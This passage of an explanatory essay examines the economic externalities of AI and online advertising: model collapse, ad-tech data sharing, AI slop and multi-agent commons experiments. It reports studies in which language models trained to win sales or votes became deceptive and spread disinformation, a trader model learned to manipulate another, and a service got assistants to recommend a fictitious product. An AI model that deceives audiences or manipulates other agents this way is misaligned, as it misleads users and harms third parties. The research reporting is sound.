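The study doesn't show that the articles caused these answers. Some of the clients were already well known, and those that published more weren't named more often. A Chinese television program provided more direct evidence in March 2026. It showed a service getting major assistants, within days, to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. Because the product didn't exist, a genuine reputation couldn't explain the recommendation.

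The accounts in this network coordinate their posts and copy articles across platforms, often within an hour, so to an assistant they could look like hundreds of independent writers who agree. The clients are mostly small sellers who each want a little more business, and the network does for them roughly what a shared pricing vendor does for landlords. A search engine or platform could therefore do more by detecting the coordination than by judging articles one at a time. The articles also change quickly. After the television program criticized ranked lists, these fell from 50 percent of the main Bilibili accounts' promotions in December 2025 to 18 percent the following September, while buyers' questions and other formats became more common.

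In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam rules also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. The clarification added no new rules, according to PPC Land.

### Training later models on AI-written pages

Developers train language models on text from the web, so mass-produced pages may also harm whoever builds the next model. In the extreme case, called model collapse, models that learn from the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and a model learns from 1,000 random pages. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 37 percent. If none does, and that model then writes all the pages the next one learns from, the bird disappears permanently from the training data. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of loss in 2024 by training a series of models, each on the output of the one before.

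The usual reply is that AI text adds to the older human text on the web rather than replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the original data. Developers can also choose what to train on, and the most-linked sites have the least AI text. Dolezal and colleagues consider collapse a practical concern now that so many new sites contain AI text, but they expect it to matter mostly for the first stage of training, because later stages rely on other data. They also say it is unclear whether collapse occurs when many different models contribute to the web.

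The newest models' writing shows no sign of collapse, at least by the crude test of whether a detector can identify it as AI-written. He and Govindan's detector scored text from these models as more human-like than text from older ones, even though much of the web was already AI-written when developers trained the newest models. A gradual loss of variety is more plausible than a collapse, given how similar AI-written pages are to each other. Developers can limit this loss by filtering their data, but they have to pay for the filtering, while the publisher of a 10-cent page pays nothing toward it.

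## Online advertising: attention and personal data

Many pages that compete for search traffic earn money from ads, as do most news sites, free apps and social networks. On independent sites and apps, software usually buys and sells each ad while the page loads. A single ad costs the advertiser less than half a cent, so nobody involved gains much from it, but a reader may see hundreds in a day.

### From page load to payment

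When a reader opens an article, the publisher's ad server offers an empty ad slot to one or more exchanges. Each exchange sends a bid request to buying platforms that act for advertisers. The request typically contains the page's address, the lowest acceptable price, the type of device, a rough location and, where available, an identifier that lets bidders recognize the reader. If a buying platform has a record of the same reader looking at tents yesterday, it may bid for a tent seller. The highest bidder usually wins and pays what it bid. This process, called real-time bidding, takes a fraction of a second.

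The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, audits this trade using its members' records. In early 2026 the advertisers in ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) paid a median of $4.41 per thousand ads. The half with the best results spent 14.3 cents of each dollar on buying platforms, including 3.4 cents for data. Exchanges and other selling platforms took 12.8 cents, and publishers received the remaining 72.9. These figures exclude advertising agencies' fees and the cost of ad servers.

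Each party has a sensible reason to share the reader's data a little more widely. A publisher that withholds the identifier gets lower bids, because advertisers will pay more to reach a known tent shopper than a stranger. An exchange that contacts fewer bidders gets lower prices. The losing bidders also receive the data. Contracts generally restrict how they may use it, but neither the publisher nor the reader can easily check whether they comply.

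### One more ad

At $18 an hour, a second of attention is worth half a cent. An ad that takes one second therefore uses attention worth slightly more than the advertiser pays for the ad. This ratio is far lower than the one for spam, which is around 100. Many ads also get no attention, and a few are useful. But a publisher deciding whether to add another ad considers only the readers it might lose.

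*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually long experiment in which Pandora, an American music service, measured that loss. The experiment ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and included almost 35 million people, with nine randomly assigned groups of listeners hearing different numbers of ads, from 2.7 to about five an hour. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1 percent, mostly because people listened on fewer days or left altogether. The decline took more than a year to level off, and in the first month it was only about a third as large.

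A publisher that tests an extra ad for a few weeks will therefore underestimate the harm to its own business. But even the full loss would hardly have discouraged Pandora. One more ad per hour was 28 percent more than usual, so with 2 percent less listening, people would still have heard about 25 percent more ads in total. Listeners may have minded the ads more than this small drop suggests, since they may have had no better free alternative. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which listening also took over a year to settle.

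Pandora bore the loss of its own listeners, but on the open web much of the loss falls on other publishers, because a reader who installs an ad blocker usually blocks ads everywhere. Suppose a reader visits 50 sites, each of which earns 20 cents a month from ads shown to that reader. One site adds a video ad that earns it another cent that month but raises the chance that the reader blocks all ads that month by one in 500. The expected loss to the 50 sites is 2 cents, of which the site with the video bears only 0.04 cents. Each site would therefore gain by adding a video, but if all of them did, together they would lose twice what they gained.

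Readers can also learn to ignore ads. Goli and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hohnhold and others at Google, which found that people who saw more search ads became less likely to click on ads over time. Google responded by halving the number of ads in its mobile search results. A company that owns the whole page has a reason to show fewer ads, but a small site that does so has little effect on how readers treat ads elsewhere.

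### What one person's data reveal about another

When people share data about themselves, they also reveal something about relatives, neighbors and anyone else who resembles them. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this lowers the price of everyone's data. In the paper's model, a platform guesses a characteristic of each person and measures what it has learned by the reduction in its average squared error.

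Suppose that knowing everything about Dana would be worth $10 to a platform but cost her $20 in lost privacy, and that the same is true of her brother Eli. The platform should then not collect data on either of them. Dana's data reveal half of what there is to know about her and, because she and Eli are so alike (a correlation of about 0.89), 40 percent of what there is to know about him.

| | Only Dana sells | Both sell |
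|---|---|---|
| What the platform learns about Dana | 50% | 62.5% |
| What the platform learns about Eli | 40% | 62.5% |
| Value of this to the platform | $9.00 | $12.50 |
| Lowest price a seller will accept | $10.00 | $4.50 |
| Total the platform pays | $10.00 | $9.00 |

Once Dana has sold, Eli has already lost 40 percent of his privacy. Selling his own data costs him only another 22.5 percent, or $4.50, and Dana is in the same position if Eli sells. In general, if complete exposure costs each person v and the correlation is ρ, the price when both sell is

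price = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

The platform makes $3.50 by buying from both Dana and Eli. Each loses $12.50 worth of privacy and receives $4.50, so each is $8 worse off, which equals the harm done by the other's sale. The externality ratio is about 4.6. Buying from both also costs the platform less than buying from one.

This outcome requires Dana and Eli to expect each other to sell. If each expected the other to refuse, neither would accept less than $10. The platform could guarantee both sales by paying one of them $10 and the other $4.50, but the total of $14.50 is more than the data are worth to it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can bring about the outcome it prefers. That seems reasonable where most people already share their data, but less so for a new service.

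When people value privacy differently, the harm doesn't depend on expectations. Suppose complete exposure would cost Dana $5 and Eli $30. The platform pays Dana $2.50 and gets information worth $9 about the two of them. Eli sells nothing and loses $12 without compensation. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

The correlation between Dana and Eli is unusually high. But much weaker correlations can make the trade harmful overall when many people share data, because each can reveal a little about the same person. The model can't show how large the harm is in practice, because that depends on how much people value privacy. But people would also accept a low price for their data if others had already given most of the information away, which weakens the common argument that anyone who gives up data for almost nothing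 must value privacy very little.

### Pages built to carry ads

Advertisers bear some of the waste themselves. A made-for-advertising site buys cheap visits, often through sensational links on other sites, and packs its pages with ads. If it pays 2 cents for a visitor and earns a tenth of a cent from each of the 30 ads it shows that person, it makes a profit of one cent. The visitor wastes time, and the advertisers pay for ads that hardly anyone looks at.

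In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) published an audit of 21 advertisers that had spent $123 million on 35.5 billion ads. Only 36 cents of each dollar paid for ads that people could see on acceptable pages. Another 29 cents went to fees, and the other 35 cents went to ads that were out of view, loaded by bots, impossible to measure or placed on made-for-advertising sites.

Those sites accounted for 15 percent of spending in 2023 but 0.8 percent two years later, according to ANA (2025). The share fell below half a percent later in 2025 and was 1.1 percent in early 2026. Advertisers could reduce it quickly because they were paying the cost and could stop buying from such sites, but readers and people like Eli have no comparable remedy.

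The latest audit, ANA (2026), found that 45.1 percent of spending in the second quarter of 2026 reached acceptable ads and 27.2 percent went to fees. ANA called 45.1 percent a record, but an ANA release (2025) had given 47.1 percent for the third quarter of 2025, so small changes between quarters probably mean little. The participants also change. They are volunteers, and companies that ask for their records presumably waste less than those that don't.

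Some of what the audits count as loss isn't a social cost. An ad that nobody can measure may still have reached a reader, and fees pay for some useful work. The estimated total loss rose from $20 billion to $26.8 billion in two years, according to MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years*. The increase is probably due to growth in spending.

AI has made it cheaper to fill such sites. TAG (2026), an industry group that fights advertising fraud, estimated with ANA that 1.3 to 2.4 percent of automated ad spending on the open web went to "AI slop", meaning worthless mass-produced AI pages. About 88 percent of this slop was also made-for-advertising content, according to EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising*.

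Slop scored better than ordinary pages on the usual measures of quality. People could see 77.2 percent of its ads, compared with 74.9 percent elsewhere, and bots loaded fewer of them. Advertisers paid $7.08 per thousand acceptable ads on slop pages and $6.15 on clean ones, PPC Land reports. These measures test whether a person could see the ad, which is easy to ensure on a page designed around its ads, but not whether the page was worth visiting.

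### Is it a fair exchange?

Defenders of advertising say that users accept ads in exchange for free services, and the best evidence about users largely supports them. Since 2013 Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed of a random 0.5 percent of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53,083 people with and without ads in 13 countries. Each person was offered an amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and told that some of those who accepted would really be paid.

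The median user wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Either the ads did little harm or their benefits, such as helping people discover products, made up for it. But the study could easily have missed a true loss of $2 a month per user, which would total $2.4 billion a year across 100 million users. The survey also excluded people who disliked the ads enough to leave Facebook. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

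The $31 may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Participants knew less about the news but reported greater well-being, and afterward they valued Facebook less.

Pandora's listeners had a clearer choice, since they could avoid ads for $4.99 a month. Only about 1 percent of those in the experiment were paying when it began, though more subscribed when they heard more ads. Most presumably preferred hearing the ads to paying or going without the music.

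In terms of attention, the exchange is therefore probably fair for many users. But it doesn't compensate people outside it for their losses. Eli may never have used the service that learned about him from Dana, and a careful publisher gets nothing when another site's video drives a reader to block ads. The Facebook experiment can't measure such losses, because it compares individual users on a platform where nearly everyone else still sees ads.

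It also leaves out benefits to people who don't see the ads. Advertising can help new companies find customers and compete with established companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deisenroth and others, which found that when digital advertising in the United States became less effective, markets became more concentrated and prices rose. Deisenroth works at Meta, which would benefit from that conclusion, but the effect is plausible.

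### Privacy rules and large companies

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and generally requires a valid reason, often consent, for using personal data. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied a company that tracked visitors to online travel sites. After the law took effect, the company could observe 12.5 percent fewer visitors, but it could follow the rest for longer. Some people had protected themselves by deleting their cookies, which made each of them look like several new visitors. When they opted out instead, the remaining data became easier to interpret, which made the people still in it easier to track.

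The law also seems to have favored large technology companies, at least at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect, and the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Sites had returned to their old number of suppliers by the end of the year.

Advertising was already highly concentrated. Digiday cites an estimate by the research firm Jounce Media that 100 publishers receive 80 percent of automated ad spending. Many small sellers still exist, since the less successful half of advertisers in ANA's early 2026 benchmark bought ads on 67,049 sites and apps. But small sellers receive a minority of the money, so describing the industry as a crowd of mildly profit-seeking agents would be misleading.

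Google runs a leading ad server for publishers and a leading ad exchange. In April 2025 a US judge ruled that it had illegally tied them together. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that Google also used auction rules that favored its own business. One rule, called Last Look, let its exchange see the best rival bid before placing its own. If a rival offered $3 per thousand ads and a bidder on Google's exchange would have paid $5, Google could win the slot for just over $3.

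In September 2026 the judge ordered Google to change its conduct but not to sell either business. The European Commission has taken the view that only a sale would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Breaking up Google's business might raise publishers' income, but it would not give anyone a reason to consider Eli's privacy. More exchanges could also send the data to more companies.

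### Advertising to and by AI agents

Marketers increasingly use AI to place ads. In a survey of 2,020 marketers by DoubleVerify, which sells advertising software, half used third-party AI tools for bidding in 2026, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Yet the time they spent adjusting campaigns by hand fell by only 14 minutes a week, to just under ten hours (Rijo, 2026, *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds*). If these tools optimize for whether people can see an ad, they may send even more money to AI slop.

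Ads now also appear in chatbot conversations. In September 2026, Amazon began a US pilot that lets its advertisers buy space inside ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers*). *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that people can scroll past or block an ordinary ad. That is much harder when the sales pitch is part of the chatbot's answer.

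*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments in which Salvi and colleagues tested chatbot sales pitches on 2,012 people. The researchers chose some e-books at random to be "sponsored". People picked these books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared as sponsored search results. But when offered a choice between keeping their book and taking $1, people in the chatbot group were not significantly less likely to keep it, so there is little evidence that the chatbot left them with books they didn't want.

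When an AI agent does the shopping, ads no longer take up a person's attention, but they can still affect the purchase. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) had agents book hotels and found that they neither ignored ads nor consistently avoided them. The agents responded mainly to keywords and to structured data such as prices and availability, while pictures and emotional appeals matter more to people.

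*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested agents in a simulated online shop whose products, prices and labels the researchers could vary. Agents were less likely to choose a product labeled as sponsored and more likely to choose one the shop endorsed. The order of products on the page also affected which ones agents chose, though the most favorable positions differed between models.

Agents that give less weight to labeled ads protect their users only while sellers keep labeling their ads. A seller who loses sales by labeling an ad can instead rewrite the product description to suit the agent, or pay for articles that the agent will find. If many sellers do this, product descriptions will become less reliable for every agent that reads them and for people who shop for themselves.

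## Experiments with populations of AI agents

The hotel and shopping experiments tested agents one at a time. Other researchers put several agents into the same simulated world, where each agent's choices affect the others, and vary the number of agents, the model they run on or the size of a shared resource. Trivedi and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks miss the effects agents have on each other because a fixed test doesn't change in response to the system it tests. The simulations are small and some are crude, but they can help show whether a collective failure comes from the number of agents, poor reasoning or what the agents are rewarded for.

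### When agents act alike

Suppose N agents each decide every minute whether to use a service, and each does so with probability q. Average demand is Nq. How far demand strays from the average depends on c, the correlation between any two agents' decisions, which is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing:

variance of demand = Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)c]

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) derives this formula for AI agents that share a limited resource. With 1,000 agents and q = 0.1, average demand is 100 requests a minute. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 9.5, so a server that can handle 130 requests a minute would almost never fail. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 95, so the margin of 30 requests no longer offers much protection.

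Adding agents makes total demand steadier if they are independent, but hardly helps if they are correlated. The standard deviation is 0.3 percent of average demand with a million independent agents, but stays near 95 percent with a correlation of 0.1, however many agents there are. Demand from 1,000 such agents is no steadier than demand from ten independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more extreme case, a prediction market where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, their average correlation would be about 0.7.

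Correlation makes demand more extreme in both directions, but it doesn't necessarily make overloads more frequent. Suppose seven agents share a resource that can serve two of them, and each requests it with probability 2/7.

| | Independent agents | Seven agents moving as one |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an overload | 32% | 29% |
| Average excess demand per round | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| Excess demand in an overloaded round | 1.4 | 5 |

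The herd overloads the resource slightly less often but does about three times as much damage, if damage is proportional to the excess. Experiments that report only how often overloads happen can therefore make a herd look safer than it is.

### Seven small models and a scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven agents sharing a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents ran on six small language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with one model used twice. Each round, a model received recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4," and predicted the next number. Separate software that knew the capacity converted this prediction into a probability that demand would fit. A "disposition" setting between 0 and 1 determined how strongly the agent leaned toward following this forecast or doing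 the opposite, and a weighted coin flip then decided whether it used the resource. An agent gained a point for using the resource when demand fit or staying out when it didn't, and lost a point otherwise.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips, with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions adapt to their scores |
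| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models whose dispositions adapt |
| 5 | Level 4, plus software that sorts agents with similar dispositions into groups |

When the resource could serve three agents or fewer, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When it could serve four or more, levels 4 and 5 had the fewest, with almost none at the highest capacities. The crossover came when capacity was about half the population, and this was also true with 11 and 15 agents. Sorting agents into groups reduced overloads when the resource was scarce and increased them when it was plentiful. With 15 agents, the reduction was 12 percentage points when capacity was 40 percent of the population, and the increase was 9 points when capacity was 67 percent.

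Johnson also found that some agents did well even though the population as a whole did badly. When the resource had room for only one agent, the level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84 percent of rounds, while the resource was overloaded in about 92 percent. An agent that uses the resource wins only if it isn't overloaded, so most of these wins must have come from correctly staying out, and the winners seldom used the resource successfully.

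The title's claim about intelligence is much stronger than the evidence. The models are tiny and old, and they only predict digits. Johnson argues that small devices will run models of about this size, but the experiment also assigned the agents their dispositions, spread evenly from full agreement with the forecast to full opposition. The baseline also starts with the right access rate, while the other populations have to find it.

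A simple calculation shows how much this last point matters. Suppose seven fair coins, with no language model at all, replaced the sophisticated agents.

| Capacity | Overloads with coins set to the right rate | Overloads with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 on, which is the same crossover. Johnson reports that in level 5 the average number of agents using the resource stayed around three or four even when there was room for more. The main result may therefore mostly reflect agents that request the resource about half the time, whatever its capacity. That would be poor reasoning, and a model that can divide the capacity by the number of agents, such as two by seven, could correct it.

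### Larger models in the same kind of game

Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with commercial models, which were told the capacity and the number of players. Four agents shared a resource with room for two. Groups built on GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds, and groups built on smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had decided by a fair coin flip, the group would have overloaded it in 31 percent. The runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how much randomness the software added, so Mori and Johnson accept that model size may not explain the difference between the groups.

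They suggest that the agents reasoned alike and therefore acted together. Their data point to a simpler explanation, at least for groups in which every agent had the same personality: overloads depended on how often each agent made requests. When the resource had room for only one agent, three agents told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89 percent of rounds. Their choices were almost uncorrelated, although the measure treats an agent that always makes the same choice as uncorrelated with the others. Three independent agents that each made a request 80 percent of the time would overload the resource about as often. Three agents told to be cautious overloaded it in only 25 percent of rounds.

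There is better evidence of agents getting in each other's way because they reason alike. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, a warning sent nearly all the agents to the same road. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B, which had ten steps to collect eight items and couldn't communicate. If both chose the same item, neither got it. With an ordinary prompt, they finished in 41 percent of attempts and got nothing in almost half of their steps. Pairing Qwen with a different model raised the success rate only to 53 percent.

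A more detailed prompt raised the success rate to 99 percent. It told each agent to work out a division of the items that the other would also arrive at, then take the share that matched its label, Leader or Follower. When Yuan and colleagues removed the labels, the same prompt succeeded only 13 percent of the time. Identical agents in identical situations have no basis for deciding which of them should go first. If both choose randomly among eight items, using the same probabilities, they will collide at least one time in eight on average. Better reasoning can prevent most collisions, but only if something distinguishes the agents.

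### Fishing out a lake

An overfished lake may not recover when fishing stops, unlike a crowded wireless channel, which recovers as soon as users back off. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently. The agents can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely, but if each takes 11 and nobody adjusts, the lake won't have enough fish for the fourth month's catch.

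Over 12 months, a careful group catches 600 tons, while a group that empties the lake at once catches 100. Yet each agent has a reason to take slightly more than its share. An extra ton leaves the lake 2 tons short the next month. If all five agents equally split the cut in catch needed to refill the lake, the agent that took the extra ton gains 1 ton and loses 0.4 tons.

In 2024 most models did far worse than this temptation alone would explain. Many emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs across the lake and two similar settings, a pasture and a polluted river. When a group started with only four GPT-4o agents and a selfish newcomer joined after three months, the number of runs that lasted all 12 months fell to 5 of 15.

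*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that a one-sentence hint helped agents considerably. The hint gave the sustainable limit and stated that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Agents could gain as much by overfishing as before, but they no longer had to calculate the limit themselves, which suggests that many of the early failures came from not working out the consequences.

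The problem persists in newer models. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B and no discussion between agents. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted an average of 27 percent of the 12 rounds. A prompt asking agents to infer the others' intentions reduced this to 16 percent, apparently because an agent that expects the others to overharvest has a reason to do it first. A prompt about dividing the work raised it to 85 percent, but it also told agents to split anything that one takes from the rest, so some of the improvement came from an instruction to share rather than from better foresight.

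Yuan and colleagues also raised the population from 5 to 100 agents while keeping the resource the same size. Under every ordinary prompt, groups of 50 almost always collapsed, and even the best prompt became less effective beyond 20 agents. The sustainable share falls from 10 units each with five agents to half a unit each with 100. Since agents can take only whole units, at least half of the 100 must take nothing to sustain the resource. Results from small experiments may also fail to predict the behavior of large populations for other reasons. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the shared biases that emerge when agents interact change in strength and form as the group grows.

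In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each of five agents needed 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that ran out of savings starved. In half the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A run succeeded if the fishery lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

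| Fishery | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful: yields 50 units a round, and the agents need 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declining: just enough over the whole run | 5% | 5% |
| Too small: yield falls to 28 units | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain from laws in the plentiful fishery could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. The 52.5 percent is more informative because it means these agents failed almost half the time when the lake could easily feed them all, so neither scarcity nor the number of agents made failure unavoidable.

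In the smallest fishery, by contrast, 28 units feed exactly four agents, so restraint alone can't save all five. Agents often proposed expelling a member, but across the three fisheries they passed only 1.6 percent of the bills whose preview named the member to be expelled. When Rehm turned on extended reasoning, which helped the agents decide who should leave, success in the smallest fishery rose to 27.5 percent, and every successful group had reduced its membership. A starting reserve of 100 units worked just as well and usually kept all five agents in the group. The harm in this fishery does come from having more agents than it can feed.

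*Draining the Energy Commons* separates self-interest from short-sightedness by instructing each agent to keep its own electricity supply going for the whole run. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 drew from a shared reserve that refilled fastest when half full. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest refill rate. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, they drained it in 29 of 30 runs, although they could have prevented this by switching off some equipment or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

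The researchers then calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued electricity one round later at 95 percent of its value now, but at 90 percent they would drain it much as the models did. The models therefore failed at their assigned goal. More reasoning effort clearly helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46 to 10 percent. The other two did no better, so more reasoning is not a reliable fix, at least for small models like these.

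### Training models to win customers and votes

Foresight is less likely to help when the harmful action is what pays. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. The models got better at it and also became less honest:

| Contest | Gain | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
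| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so their importance depends on the starting level. If 10 of every 100 sales pitches were deceptive before training, a 14 percent increase would raise that to 11.4. Disinformation on social media increased much more, almost tripling.

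The harm here comes from the incentive, since a single seller with no rivals could also gain by misleading customers, and a more capable model might just mislead them more skillfully. Competition does add waste, because vote shares total 100 percent. If every candidate trains a model this way, they can't all gain 4.9 percent, but voters still get the extra disinformation from all of them.

A simulated audience that rewards deception may be easier to fool than real buyers, who can compare offers or ask questions. The pricing experiments had a similar limitation, since their simulated customers followed a fixed formula. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation of both sides of the trade. Customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, and buy, possibly after negotiating. Researchers can measure how much customers and businesses benefit,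 compare that with what ideal behavior would achieve, and test whether manipulative sellers exploit the buying agents. Such tests matter because dishonest selling is profitable only while enough buyers fall for it.

### Traders who read the same news

In 2007, funds that had never dealt with each other lost money together because they owned the same shares. Investors who rely on similar language models could end up in the same position. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market situations. The researchers then removed the part of each answer that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its value. What remained was more similar among more capable models, and whether the same company had built the models made no clear difference. This evidence is limited because the 21 pairs of models compared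 come from only seven models. Still, the similarity was large enough that combining any number of these models would remove no more than about half of the variation left in a single model's trades.

Acting alike can be useful when all the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Some traders traded at random, and the rest were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 model. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

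Ross and colleagues then added eight comments per round, all asserting that the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With these comments, the AI traders made the market worse, and the damage grew with their numbers. When they were the only traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, whereas all three models had always done so when the comments were harmless.

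One misled trader among many well-informed ones mostly loses its own money, because others can profit by trading against it. When every trader believes the same false report, no one is left to trade against the error. The experiment therefore shows a harm that depends on how many traders are misled together, though a model better at recognizing false reports might avoid it. The test was also unusually hard, because the comments all agreed, no other source contradicted them, and they included instructions to trade on the lower value.

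Investment firms still have a reason to choose similar models. Each firm wants the most capable model available, and the added risk from using similar models falls mostly on the rest of the market. Someone could also profit by supplying a false report. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated trader that controlled a language model posting on social media. The trader learned to manipulate another trader that relied on those posts, raising its profit by about 50 percent.

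The same survey reports conflicting evidence on herding. In one simulation of up to 1,000 AI investors, optimism spread until it produced price bubbles. In Federal Reserve experiments, AI agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Another study found that models tend to copy analysts' ratings when these appear in the prompt.

These results may be consistent, because "herding" can mean either copying other traders or simply trading alike. If a thousand agents ignore the crowd and rely on their own information, but all get that information from the same analyst, they will all buy at once without copying one another. A firm that checks only whether its agent imitates other traders would miss this. Researchers can measure such similarity in actual trades, but the survey found no study that had done so for AI agents trading in live markets.

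## Charges, limits and changes to the agents themselves

An agent that overloads a server or empties a lake bears only part of the harm it causes. The most direct remedy is to charge it for the rest. Suppose an action is worth s to the agent, costs the agent c and does harm worth h to everyone else. The agent acts when s is more than c, but the action is worthwhile overall only when s is more than c + h. With a fee of t, the agent acts when s is more than c + t, so setting t = h makes it act exactly when the action is worthwhile overall. Economists call this fee a corrective charge, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou.

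### Setting the fee

In a variation on the thousand-sender example, the value of a message to its sender ranges evenly from $0 to $20. Sending is free, and each message still costs its readers $10 in total.

| Fee per message | Messages sent | Gain to senders before the fee | Cost to readers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $5 | 750 | $9,375 | $7,500 | $1,875 |
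| $10 | 500 | $7,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| $15 | 250 | $4,375 | $2,500 | $1,875 |
| $20 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The fee is a transfer, so it doesn't affect the net benefit. At $5, senders still send 250 messages that cost more than they are worth, and at $15 they hold back 250 that would have been worth sending. Either mistake loses only a quarter of the possible benefit, so a roughly correct fee is much better than none. Larger errors are more serious, and the two estimates of how long a spam email takes to deal with, one second and five, differ by a factor of five. In this example, a fee five times too low would keep 36 percent of the possible benefit, and a fee five times too high would stop all messages.

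The same rule works under free entry. In Gordon's fishery, a charge of $40 a day per boat would stop entry at 40 boats, the most profitable number, because each boat would catch $60 of fish and pay $60 in costs and charges. The charge would raise $1,600 a day. But the boat owners who stayed would make no profit, as before, and 40 others would have to leave. People who use a shared resource may therefore oppose a charge that makes the resource far more productive, unless they get some of the revenue.

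The harm from one more action also changes with circumstances. In the earlier queue, an extra request delays others by 1.2 minutes at 50 percent of capacity and by 54 minutes at 90 percent. At $18 an hour, the charge should be 36 cents in the first case and $16.20 in the second. *GridEmail* (Soysa, Buyya and Nath, 2003) gives a similar example for email. A reader sets aside 15 minutes for messages that take three minutes each and are worth 15 points each. The first five do no harm. Each later message displaces other work worth 30 points, so ten messages leave the reader no better off than none. The paper suggests a price that rises with the number of messages already waiting.

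They also point out that a price blocks messages that mainly benefit the recipient. A stranger who has found a security flaw in curl may be willing to report it for free but not to pay to report it.

### Paying with computing time

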